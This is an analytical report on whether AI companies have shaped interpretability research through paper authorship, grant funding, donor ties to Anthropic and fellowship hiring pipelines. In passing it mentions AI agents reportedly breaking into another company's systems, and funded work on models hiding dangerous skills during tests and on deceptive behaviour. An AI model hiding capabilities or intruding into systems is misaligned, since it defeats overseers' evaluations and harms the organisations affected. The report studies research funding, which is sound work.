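This analysis is informed judgement, and it deliberately leaves out what the companies' staff and leaders believe. Judging by the papers, this seems to be a big omission. Delaney and colleagues say that Anthropic produced "12 out of the 17" interpretability papers. The 17 seems to be left over from an earlier version of their report, which missed some papers because of a coding error. If so, Anthropic wrote 12 to 14 of the 19 papers, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI together wrote the other five to seven. All three companies want to hire good people, face the same regulators and would like better models, so these shared incentives can't easily explain why Anthropic published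 about twice as much as the other two combined. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's particular history and values may be the reason.

This also makes "industry" a slightly misleading word here, because if company papers shaped interpretability in these years, the papers that did so came mostly from one company.

In a footnote, Delaney and colleagues remark that academia may be well suited to mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can improve the methods without the very largest models and the results make good papers, which academic careers require. If they are right, much of the field's work could continue without company involvement, though studies of closed commercial models could not.

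### A small field growing fast

Nineteen papers in two and a half years was a lot for the field at the time. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) used software to label the topics of 80,814 papers from the main programmes of five big AI conferences. It found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The 2025 papers appeared at three of the five conferences.

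Part of this growth comes from the growth of AI research overall. The five conferences accepted 14,399 papers in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025. The number of mechanistic interpretability papers grew 3.7-fold, while their share of the total grew 2.7-fold, from 0.19% to 0.51%, or about one paper in 200. Khanbayov and Kurban think the field could produce 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

The true numbers are certainly higher. The software relied on keywords and titles, so it could miss a paper on sparse autoencoders that didn't contain the word "mechanistic". It also left out workshops, where new topics often appear first, and anything companies published only on their own websites.

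Dividing Delaney and colleagues' 19 papers by Khanbayov and Kurban's totals would not give industry's share of the field, because the two counts cover different periods and largely different places of publication. But the companies' share has probably fallen, since their output would have had to grow nearly fourfold in a year to keep up with growth at the conferences.

### The count that nobody has made

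No published study appears to have counted interpretability authors by employer. Most of the pieces for one already exist, but the result would depend heavily on the counting rule. Imagine a paper on sparse autoencoders with four authors. The first is a PhD student, the next two work at the same university, and the last works at Anthropic. The paper appears at a conference but not on Anthropic's website, and the authors thank only a government funder. The existing studies would treat it in five different ways:

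| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Any author from a for-profit company (Aitken and colleagues) | An industry paper |
| Any author from the 100 largest listed technology companies (Abdalla and colleagues) | Not an industry paper, because Anthropic was not on the list |
| First author's employer, or publication on a company website (Delaney and colleagues) | Left out |
| Company thanked in the acknowledgements (*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*) | Not industry-funded |
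| Each institution's share of the authors (Strauss and colleagues) | A quarter of a paper for Anthropic |

The fractional authorship rule in the last row comes from a study of safety research more broadly. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It found 383 papers on safety and reliability from the companies and 795 from the universities. Across all research on generative AI, with each paper divided among its authors' institutions, the companies had 1,527 papers and 119,845 citations, and the universities had 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations. The companies therefore averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities 22.

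Fractional authorship is probably the best way to count interpretability papers too, because they often have many authors from many places. Researchers could start from Khanbayov and Kurban's data, which are public and include a topic label for every paper, and then take the authors' employers from the papers. They would have to add papers from company websites by hand. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex, the large open database they used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so a count that relied on it would miss the company that probably matters most.

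Such a count should also include workshop papers and the forum posts where the safety community shared much of its early work. It should cover "interpretability" in general as well as "mechanistic interpretability", because otherwise it would miss the older university research and make the field's early years look more corporate than they were. It would also need more categories than "industry" and "academia", because a research fellow may list only the fellowship as an affiliation, even if the mentor who chose the topic works for a frontier developer.

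### Why a share of papers does not measure capture

Even a perfect count of papers and authors would not show that the research changed or that industry benefited, and capture requires both. A researcher who moves from a university to Anthropic and continues the same project raises industry's share without changing the research.

Industry's share of the field can fall while its influence grows. For example, each university paper that followed up on Anthropic's 2023 sparse autoencoder results would lower industry's share, even though it was a response to a company's work.

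The topics of company papers are more informative than the total number. Abdalla and colleagues broke down company papers by subject and found that some companies' research follows their business. Salesforce, which sells software for dealing with customers, works on dialogue systems, and Google's parent company publishes heavily on machine translation. Companies can be expected to study what they sell, so evidence of capture would have to show that researchers outside the companies moved towards the same topics because of the companies.

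Publication dates would help show whether companies influence what university researchers study. If a topic became popular among university authors only after a company had published on it, the company probably prompted their interest, though perhaps only because its results were good. Aitken and colleagues, who faced the same difficulty, state that their figures do not prove capture, and that proof is exceedingly hard to get without evidence of intent or a way to know what researchers would otherwise have done.

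## Who pays for interpretability research

Frontier developers pay for their own staff's interpretability research. Researchers elsewhere rely on university salaries and grants from philanthropists, governments and sometimes the developers themselves.

Developers do not publish what they spend on interpretability. An outsider could count a team's members and estimate their pay, but would not know how much computing power the company gives them, which may well be the larger cost. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what share of the field's funding comes from companies.

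Grants to outsiders are easier to trace. These are the main programmes that have supported interpretability or could have done so:

| Funder and programme | Amount | Recipients | Ties to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 alignment call | $15.7 million, all topics | Five interpretability researchers, all at universities, among 23 named recipients | Main donor had invested in Anthropic, and an Anthropic founder wrote the interpretability brief |
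| OpenAI, Superalignment grants, 2023 | $10 million, all topics | Academics, nonprofits and individuals | The funder is a frontier developer |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, all topics | Universities, nonprofits and small firms | The funder is the developers' industry body |
| US National Science Foundation, National Deep Inference Fabric, 2024 | $9 million | Northeastern University | None evident |
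| Open Philanthropy, 2025 technical safety call | About $40 million planned, 21 topics | Open to academics, nonprofits and new organisations | Same main donor, and a co-founder now works at Anthropic |
| UK AI Security Institute, alignment fund, 2025 | £15 million, all topics | Open to outside researchers | Anthropic is one of several backers |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million per project | Open to individuals and institutions worldwide | Google's former chief executive co-founded the funder |

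Most of these sums cover AI safety or alignment in general, so adding them up would greatly overstate spending on interpretability. The table leaves out ordinary university and government research grants, which probably pay for much of the older lineage's work. It also leaves out fellowship stipends and investment in Goodfire.

### The brief that Chris Olah wrote

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Interpretability was one of four research directions. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million over two years, and anyone could apply, whether at a university, at a company or independently.

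Chris Olah wrote the funder's description of what it wanted from interpretability research. Bergal and Beckstead (2021), who ran the funding call and published the description in *Interpretability*, credit Olah but do not mention Olah's employer. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists Olah among the former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021, so Olah was almost certainly at Anthropic when the call came out.

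Olah asked for research that would turn a network's weights back into algorithms a person can follow, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had thought to test for. The methods needed a plausible path to explaining a whole network and could not assume in advance what the network computes. Olah expected most projects to resemble Circuits, the studies of image models that Olah's own group had published at OpenAI, but was open to other ideas.

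These requirements favoured the newer of the field's two research traditions. A probe can find only a property the researcher has already chosen to look for, so the probing studies that university language researchers had been publishing for years would have had difficulty qualifying.

It is less clear that this benefited Anthropic. Olah had pursued the same programme before the company existed, and the reasons given in the brief concern safety audits, not products. Few other people could have written the brief, since mechanistic interpretability had only a handful of researchers at the time. Bergal and Beckstead also assign Olah no role in choosing who got the money.

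The grants were fairly small. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $14,459,002 in awards made in April 2022. Open Philanthropy later raised the total to $15,700,072 and named 23 recipients. The five under interpretability were David Bau at Northeastern, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford and Roger Grosse at Toronto. If the $1 million limit held, these five received at most $5 million together. If all 23 recipients had received equal shares, the five would have received about $3.4 million.

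There is therefore some evidence for Hendrycks's allegation that Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them drove the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. Before most of the field's growth, a founder of Anthropic told a major funder what good interpretability research looks like. But a few million dollars for five university researchers cannot explain much of that growth, and the funder's preferences later moved away from Anthropic's.

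### What a funder can control

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy put out a bigger call, its *Request for Proposals* (2025). It planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research topics, seven of them under "model transparency". Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million.

Suppose a university researcher wants $500,000 to build a probe that detects when a model is about to output a false statement. The researcher first submits a 300-word expression of interest. If the funder likes it, the researcher submits a full proposal, and the funder aims to decide about two months after receiving it.

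The funder has most control over the topic. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite topics and discouraged others, for which it set a high bar. Under model transparency, it starred only the use of a model's internals for practical tasks, and discouraged only the design of new kinds of model that are easier to understand. Probes for monitoring a model were neither starred nor discouraged. Open Philanthropy admitted that the whole list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. It also said it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its two motivations, which both concern advanced AI systems that escape human control. That would have been harder for a researcher who wanted to study bias in hiring software.

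The funder also influenced research methods. Its longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), required researchers working on probes to compare them with strong alternatives. If labelled examples are plentiful, for instance, researchers should use them to retrain the model itself as a lie detector and check whether the probe does better. Projects on practical uses of interpretability had to make similar comparisons with methods that don't look inside the model. A company that wanted flattering results about interpretability would be unlikely to set these requirements.

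Open Philanthropy set a stricter test for applicants who wanted to improve sparse autoencoders. Under the topic of finding features, it accepted only proposals that aimed to address a specific limitation or blind spot of this family of methods. It preferred substantially new techniques to small changes that raise a score. So by 2025, the funder was pushing outside researchers away from Anthropic's best-known method.

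The funder was also asking for practical results before Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams announced their own shifts toward them, so by the public dates it was not following the companies. But it may have heard in private the same doubts that later moved them, since the people involved know one another.

In one part of the guide, Open Philanthropy asked for better ways to bring out everything a model can do during safety tests, so that the model could not hide a dangerous skill. It noted that strong versions of these methods could also make a trained model more capable. Developers would benefit from that, although the stated purpose was safety.

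The imaginary researcher could spend the grant on cloud computing and on commercial models through their developers' ordinary paid services, so part of the grant would go to those developers. These services do not normally show a model's activations, so to study them the researcher would have to use an open model or get a company's permission.

The call also capped overhead, the share a university takes for its general costs, at 10% of direct costs. A cap like this would rule out Kirkham's proposal to charge a heavy overhead on company grants to pay for research unconnected to industry. Open Philanthropy is not a technology company, but a university worried about relying on it could not use this remedy either.

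Open Philanthropy stated no condition on publication. It did not ask to approve papers, which differs from what Transformer's anonymous source described at OpenAI. It also did not require grantees to publish disappointing results.

Deciding whom to fund again gives funders a less obvious form of control. A single project would typically last between six months and two years, after which the researcher needs another grant. In a draft of its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy said that it would not renew grants but might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. Any funder does something like this, and it gives researchers a reason to care what the evaluators consider outstanding. The pressure is greater when there are few other funders.

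AI safety had few philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that it and Good Ventures, the foundation behind it, held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". It asked other donors to correct its blind spots, and said it had sometimes wished that others had made different funding choices.

### Other sources of grants

Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the *Open Problems* review, is the most obvious alternative funder for interpretability. A notice of its latest call, *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, describes a pilot programme on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in models, with projects lasting one to three years. This topic is close to what Coefficient Giving and the company teams want. Researchers who dislike one funder's terms can try the other, but researchers with other interests gain little from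 having both funders.

The Long-Term Future Fund pools charitable donations and mostly makes small grants to individuals. It has supported researchers who had no university or company affiliation. Open Philanthropy has been among its donors, so the fund is only partly a separate source of money.

Companies have given outside researchers much less than philanthropists have, at least in announced programmes. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants, with interpretability among the listed topics, through its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, so grantees had little reason to count on a second round.

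The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One group of its grants, chosen from more than 100 proposals, mostly concerned dangerous abilities. According to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, for example, the fund paid SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University to compare how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Projects like these study a model from the outside, which suggests that the companies were not using their joint fund to draw outsiders into interpretability.

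Developers also give researchers free credits for using their models. The credits are useful for experiments with prompts, but rarely for interpretability.

Public money has made researchers less reliant on companies for computing power. The National Science Foundation supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service at Northeastern University, with $9 million. Researchers can use it to run experiments on the internals of very large open models without owning the hardware, but companies still decide which large models to release. David Bau, who leads the service, was one of the five interpretability grantees in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, so philanthropic and public money have supported some of the same people.

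The £15 million British alignment fund that a Transformer reader offered as a counterexample is less independent than it looks. The government's AI Security Institute leads it, but the fund's backers include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. The institute's involvement is still a partial safeguard, since a government body has its own reasons to want honest answers.

### The Anthropic stake

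Critics say that Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, is tied to a frontier developer. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion the organisation has given. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that the couple give through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving.

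Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors, in 2021, the same year as the call that included Olah's brief. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article of 19 November 2026 on what happened to the shares. Moskovitz had served as a non-voting board observer. Early in 2025 the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit. Their spokesman said they did this to avoid profiting personally from selling it, but would not name the nonprofit.

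The common claim that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares is unconfirmed. The foundation's public tax filings do not yet settle it, because the latest ones in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* are for 2024, before the transfer. The foundation had assets of $7.94 billion that year. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) put the Anthropic stake at $500 million, about 6% of that. The stake was worth billions by the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

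Moving the shares removed the couple's personal financial interest in Anthropic, but they still have a reason to want the company to do well. Fortune reports that the nonprofit is meant to reinvest the returns, so a higher share price leaves more money for the causes it supports. If those include AI safety, the field's budget will depend partly on Anthropic's value. Outsiders cannot judge how strong this tie is while the nonprofit's name and plans remain private.

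In reply to the New York Times, Moskovitz said, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", and added that Anthropic and every other frontier developer should slow down. A donor trying to protect the value of a holding would be unlikely to say this on the day the company went public. But the statement does not prove that the holding has no influence, because the people who make the grant decisions have connections of their own and he does not supervise them day to day.

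Holden Karnofsky is the clearest example. He co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic has since hired him. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, announced the same move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

It is unclear whether any of this has changed which research gets money, as capture would imply. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore is not a neutral source, since her group was refused funding, and a funder could turn down a campaign to halt AI development for many reasons.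 Coefficient Giving does support people who investigate developers. One grantee, the nonprofit Redwood Research, looked into how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so this case cannot show how the funder would treat an embarrassing investigation of Anthropic.

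For interpretability in particular, the best available evidence is the text of the calls for proposals. The 2021 call matched the tastes of an Anthropic founder, and the 2025 call discouraged routine work on Anthropic's favoured method. Neither is quite what one would expect from a funder guided by the company's commercial needs. A list of rejected interpretability proposals, with the reasons, would be a much better test, but funders do not normally publish one.

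### Gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff

A much larger financial tie may be coming. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which came to $112 billion when the company went public. That is 16 times what Coefficient Giving has given in its history. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Many employees will also have money to give, though many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

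Almost none of this money has been spent, so it cannot explain how interpretability has developed so far. It may never arrive in full, because share prices can fall and, as Transformer notes, one of the giving pledges popular among Anthropic's staff is not legally binding. Much of what does arrive will go to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health and animal welfare.

Still, even a small fraction of the founders' pledge would be very large compared with the grants in the table. One per cent would be $1.12 billion, 28 times the planned spending in the 2025 call. Coefficient Giving already invites donations from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and Transformer expects it and similar advisers to handle much of the new money.

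Transformer also describes the safeguards, which vary a lot. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it has usually been stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large developers. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees.

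Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that developers have outside bodies review their safety claims, and says that these reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, pointed out on LessWrong that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from people who own them.

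In interpretability, this matters most for groups that judge whether a company's model is safe to release. A group that judged whether Claude was safe to release would need a rule like METR's to be believed.

Coefficient Giving says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help them do this. But if the other donors are mostly Anthropic's founders and staff, a grantee could meet its target and still get most of its budget from people who made their money at one company.

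## Where fellows and trainees go to work

Grants for AI safety research usually last two years or less, so people who want to stay in the field eventually need an employer. Many newcomers find one through a fellowship, which pays them for a few months of research under an experienced mentor. If fellowships mainly lead to jobs at frontier developers, the field depends on those companies for careers even when philanthropists pay for the training.

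### From newcomer to company researcher

A software engineer who has never worked on AI and wants to do interpretability research might start with ARENA, a free bootcamp in London that teaches the technical skills for alignment research in four or five weeks. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, describes ARENA as preparation for the research fellowships.

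MATS is the best known of these fellowships. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and it made about 120 offers. MATS used a language model to screen out the weakest applications and score the rest. On the empirical track, which presumably covers most interpretability work, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine learning and software engineering together accounted for 28% of the total. The roughly 600 highest scorers then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them.

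MATS fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a project with their mentor. For autumn 2026, MATS offered them $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. Fellows hope to finish with a paper, or at least a detailed forum post. According to MATS, about three-quarters stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months.

What fellows and trainees do next depends heavily on their mentor. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said the field has too few senior people to supervise juniors. Organisations therefore want recruits who need little supervision. They trust the word of a colleague who has worked with a candidate more than qualifications, interviews or publications.

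A mentor from a frontier developer can shape a newcomer's first project and later recommend them for a job at the company, even if the company doesn't fund the fellowship. MATS, for example, thanks Coefficient Giving and other philanthropic donors for its funding, while the developers' employees serve as mentors.

Interpretability fellows may be less exposed to this than others. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that interpretability made up 26% of the programme, just behind evaluations at 27%. (The host donates to MATS, and MATS sponsors the podcast.) As interpretability mentors, Kidd named Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and several people at Goodfire and two small research groups, Timaeus and Simplex. For research on overseeing and controlling models, Kidd named several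 people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Kidd gave these examples from memory rather than a full list, but they don't suggest that frontier developers dominate interpretability mentoring at MATS.

Few people seem to follow every step of the route. For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships. Only 15% of those from MATS had done another fellowship first, and only seven people had moved directly between MATS and ARENA. The true numbers are probably higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

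### What MATS knows about its alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned), and 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) reported working on capabilities.

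MATS later corrected its list of people in capabilities work. The original list named five, but two had not finished the programme in time to belong in the survey. Two of the remaining three first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics, so the 1.4% figure counts only one of the three known cases.

Two of those three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, one alongside alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model most of its abilities. The third worked at a startup incubator on companies meant to improve AI safety, which doesn't sound much like capabilities work. The categories depend on how people see their own jobs, and the boundary between safety and capabilities work is unclear. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work".

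A bigger problem is that more than half of the alumni did not answer. If 72 people are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them are missing. The share of all alumni who worked on capabilities depends almost entirely on what those 85 were doing:

| If this share of the missing 85 worked on capabilities | Total in capabilities work | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|
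| None | 1 | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9 or 10 | 6% |
| 25% | about 22 | 14% |
| All | 86 | 55% |

The last row is implausible, since some of the missing people were surely doing something else. The correction also rules out the first row, because the two late respondents were among the missing 85 and both put themselves in the capabilities category. The minimum is therefore three people, or 1.9%.

The more encouraging result has the same problem. About 56 respondents, or 78% of those who answered, were doing alignment research, whether employed or independent. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36% to 90%.

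People who left safety work may well have been less likely to reply, since someone on a pretraining team has little reason to fill in a form for an AI safety charity. But someone busy with a new safety job might ignore the form too, so we can't tell from the survey how large the bias is.

Public profiles can be checked without relying on people to reply. Clay used them to estimate, preliminarily, that around 80% of the fellows were still working in AI safety, but he judged this quickly, with help from AI tools and no formal definition of safety work. He found 218 MATS alumni, while MATS counts 446, and one reader suggested that people who leave the field may stop listing the fellowship. That would bias the estimate upward, in the same direction as the survey.

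### Which employers they join

Another limitation of the 2024 survey is that it sorted people by the kind of work they did rather than by employer. An alignment researcher at Anthropic went into the same category as one at a small charity, so the 49% doesn't show how many worked for frontier developers.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An unsigned analysis of 106 of them, prepared for MATS's review of how it selects fellows, does include employers. It gives the share of each cohort's respondents at a "frontier lab" and the share at an AI safety organisation. The averages, weighted by cohort size, are about 81% and 95% respectively.

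The 81% figure, which would be striking evidence of dependence if it were right, is almost certainly wrong. The table puts 31 of the 33 respondents from the eighth programme at a frontier lab, but that programme took place in summer 2025, so the survey reached its fellows while they were still in it or had only just left. At least 81 of the 106 people also appear in both columns, and the analysis does not explain why. Its written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more, but the lowest share for any cohort in its table is 83%.

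According to the analysis, the survey attracted disproportionately engaged and successful alumni. The survey is more useful on how MATS helped them. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). So reputation and contacts seem to matter at least as much as what fellows learn.

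Clay's data give a rough idea of where fellows work. Most of those still in AI safety were at nonprofits. Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 (4.5%) worked at frontier developers outside the companies' safety teams. But the data don't show how many worked on the safety teams, where most of these companies' interpretability researchers probably are. About two-thirds of the profiles came from fellowships other than MATS, including several in governance and one in journalism, whose alumni have less reason to join a developer's research staff.

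None of these sources reports on interpretability fellows separately, though in 2024 MATS noticed that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among alumni who planned to continue in research. A proper count would need each fellow's topic, first employer and current employer. MATS presumably has most of this information, since it knows who mentored whom.

### Anthropic trains its own recruits

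The link between training and employment is much easier to see when a company runs the fellowship. Anthropic announced the Anthropic Fellows Program in December 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. All of its research areas concerned safety. The fellows would work full-time with Anthropic researchers but would not be employees, and the company wanted each to produce a paper.

The Anthropic fellowship now lasts four months and takes several cohorts a year. Fellows earn $3,850 a week (Jeff Rumage, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, 2026), or about $65,000 over the four months, and also get about $15,000 a month for computing. According to cleverhack, MATS now pays $1,250 a week, about a third as much, but also provides housing or helps pay for it.

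Anthropic's staff pitch project ideas, and fellows choose among them and develop them with a mentor. The company therefore decides which projects are on offer, but fellows mostly work with open models and public services, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, and aim to publish what they find. One group of interpretability fellows built and released a tool for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer, much as the Dallas study traced them. Researchers elsewhere can use it on open models, so it supports outside work in the same way as the tools that Anthropic's own staff have released.

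A large share of Anthropic's fellows go on to work for the company. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that 40% of the first cohort had joined it full-time and 80% had published their work as papers, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Expands AI Fellowship*. (Rumage gives the publication figure as more than 80%.) By autumn 2026, Anthropic had taken more than 200 fellows and reported that over 35% had joined the company and over 65% had published.

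The rate may have fallen slightly, but the number of people has grown considerably. If the first cohort was as small as planned, 40% of it was four to six people. For 200 fellows, 35% would be 70 people, though the true number is probably lower because some fellows had not finished. Anthropic says many others went to work on safety elsewhere, but doesn't give a number.

These rates do not show that the fellowship drew anyone to Anthropic who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. People who apply to a company's own programme are probably interested in working there, and the company can pick those it might want to hire. The cleverhack directory cites an estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. The best test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one.

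The programme's purpose has also widened. A September 2026 notice from USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school, lists four tracks besides safety: security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and machine learning systems and performance. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and developers use it to improve models at tasks such as coding. Work on systems and performance makes models faster or cheaper to train and run. Both can serve safety research, but they are also central to Anthropic's commercial business.

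Anthropic has a separate fellowship for philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts. According to the job advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, they "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their fields, for $100,000 to $167,000 over four months. So fellowships have become a general way for Anthropic to recruit, and interpretability is a small part of them.

Goodfire, the interpretability company, ran a three-month fellowship in San Francisco in autumn 2025, with the possibility of a permanent job for exceptional fellows. Each fellow had to produce something tangible, which could be a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure. Goodfire offered fellows the chance to co-author published research only "in some cases". A fellow could spend all three months building something to sell, a more direct commercial use of trainees than anything in Anthropic's safety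 track.

Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's programme in interpretability is the group of fellows that Nanda mentors through MATS. OpenAI employees also mentor at MATS. Because MATS selects and pays the fellows, both companies have less control over who enters and what happens afterwards than Anthropic has in its own programme.

### The argument over career capital

Companies might favour interpretability trainees because the training is useful for ordinary AI engineering. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in the 2024 comments on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a post that attributed interpretability's popularity to its usefulness for advancing AI capabilities.

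Habryka thought the main commercial incentive was career prospects, because interpretability gives better training for a standard machine learning job than any other kind of alignment research. A young researcher who chooses it also gains access to a very well-paid profession, and Habryka was "quite confident" that a non-trivial fraction of newcomers chose it partly for that reason.

Habryka also made the stronger claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to support interpretability internships and MATS projects because the companies already know how to judge this kind of work and expect these recruits to be more likely to move to capabilities work later.

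Another commenter accepted that newcomers might think this way but doubted that companies did. The commenter was sceptical that Google DeepMind supported Nanda's mentoring to find capabilities staff, and did not think the company directly funded it. They allowed that the hope of converting recruits to capabilities work might help to justify the company's safety team as a whole, but thought it would mostly be a mistake for the company. They found it plausible, though, that Anthropic's interpretability team hired juniors with this in mind.

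Habryka replied that Nanda had unusual freedom, but that Google DeepMind would be much less happy to let employees spend time mentoring if mainstream machine learning researchers did not respect the results.

The sceptical commenter was also sympathetic to the view that a high fraction of safety work at AI companies has commercial motives, and that this work has little effect on the risk of AI taking over. For staff whose stated aim is to prevent such a takeover, the commenter guessed that less than half of the funding rested on a directly commercial case. The commenter doubted that mechanistic interpretability got much extra money because companies expected to use it in products. The commenter based these impressions on experience and on thinking about what the teams do, and explicitly declined to justify them.

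Someone else in the discussion suggested, more cynically, that companies do safety research in general because it attracts talent and makes them look responsible to regulators and intellectuals. The point about talent fits Delaney and colleagues' view that interpretability helps with hiring. These benefits would also give a company a reason to pay for interpretability even if no trainee ever moved to a commercial team.

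There is decent evidence that interpretability training builds useful career capital. Engineering counts for more than a quarter of the MATS score on the empirical track. In the 2024 survey, 38% of alumni who had got past a first interview said MATS had given them career capital that employers could recognise. One respondent was about to join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately misaligned models for study, and listed career capital, savings and a hope of informing safety policy among the reasons. That person was not joining to work on interpretability, though, so other safety research can evidently lead to the same kind of job.

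It is harder to show that career capital explains why people choose interpretability. One commenter asked whether the cause might run the other way, with people who already have engineering experience choosing interpretability because it suits them. Another, who had talked to a fair number of newcomers, said they found its projects cleaner, easier to understand and less strange to explain to an academic. Interpretability projects also tend to be well defined and give quick feedback, which appeals to people who have only twelve weeks to produce a result.

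There is even less evidence for the claim about companies' motives. The people known to have gone from MATS to Anthropic's pretraining team are too few to establish a pattern, and MATS does not say what they had studied. Anthropic's newer fellowship tracks are weak evidence against the claim, at least today, because a company that wants reinforcement learning engineers can advertise a reinforcement learning fellowship. Anthropic did not have those tracks when Habryka was writing.

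To test the claim, someone would have to follow interpretability recruits for several years and see whether they move to capabilities teams more often than other safety recruits do. Surveys of first jobs would miss such moves. MATS's interviewees said that frontier developers mostly choose their own engineers for jobs building safety measures into products, so the most important career changes may happen inside a company, where outsiders can't easily count them.

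### Jobs elsewhere

Many fellows do not join frontier developers. MATS says that of its alumni who graduated before 2025, 80% work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. The 80% includes people at frontier developers, so it doesn't show how many work independently of them. The startups are better evidence that fellows have an alternative to those developers, because each one can hire other people.

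MATS alumni include the founders of Timaeus, Simplex and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has said that the organisation almost certainly would not have happened without MATS. In a 2024 survey, the founders of Timaeus thought something like their research programme would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. Timaeus and Simplex now provide interpretability mentors to MATS, so the fellowship has helped create some of the field's alternatives to company mentors. In 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to start organisations.

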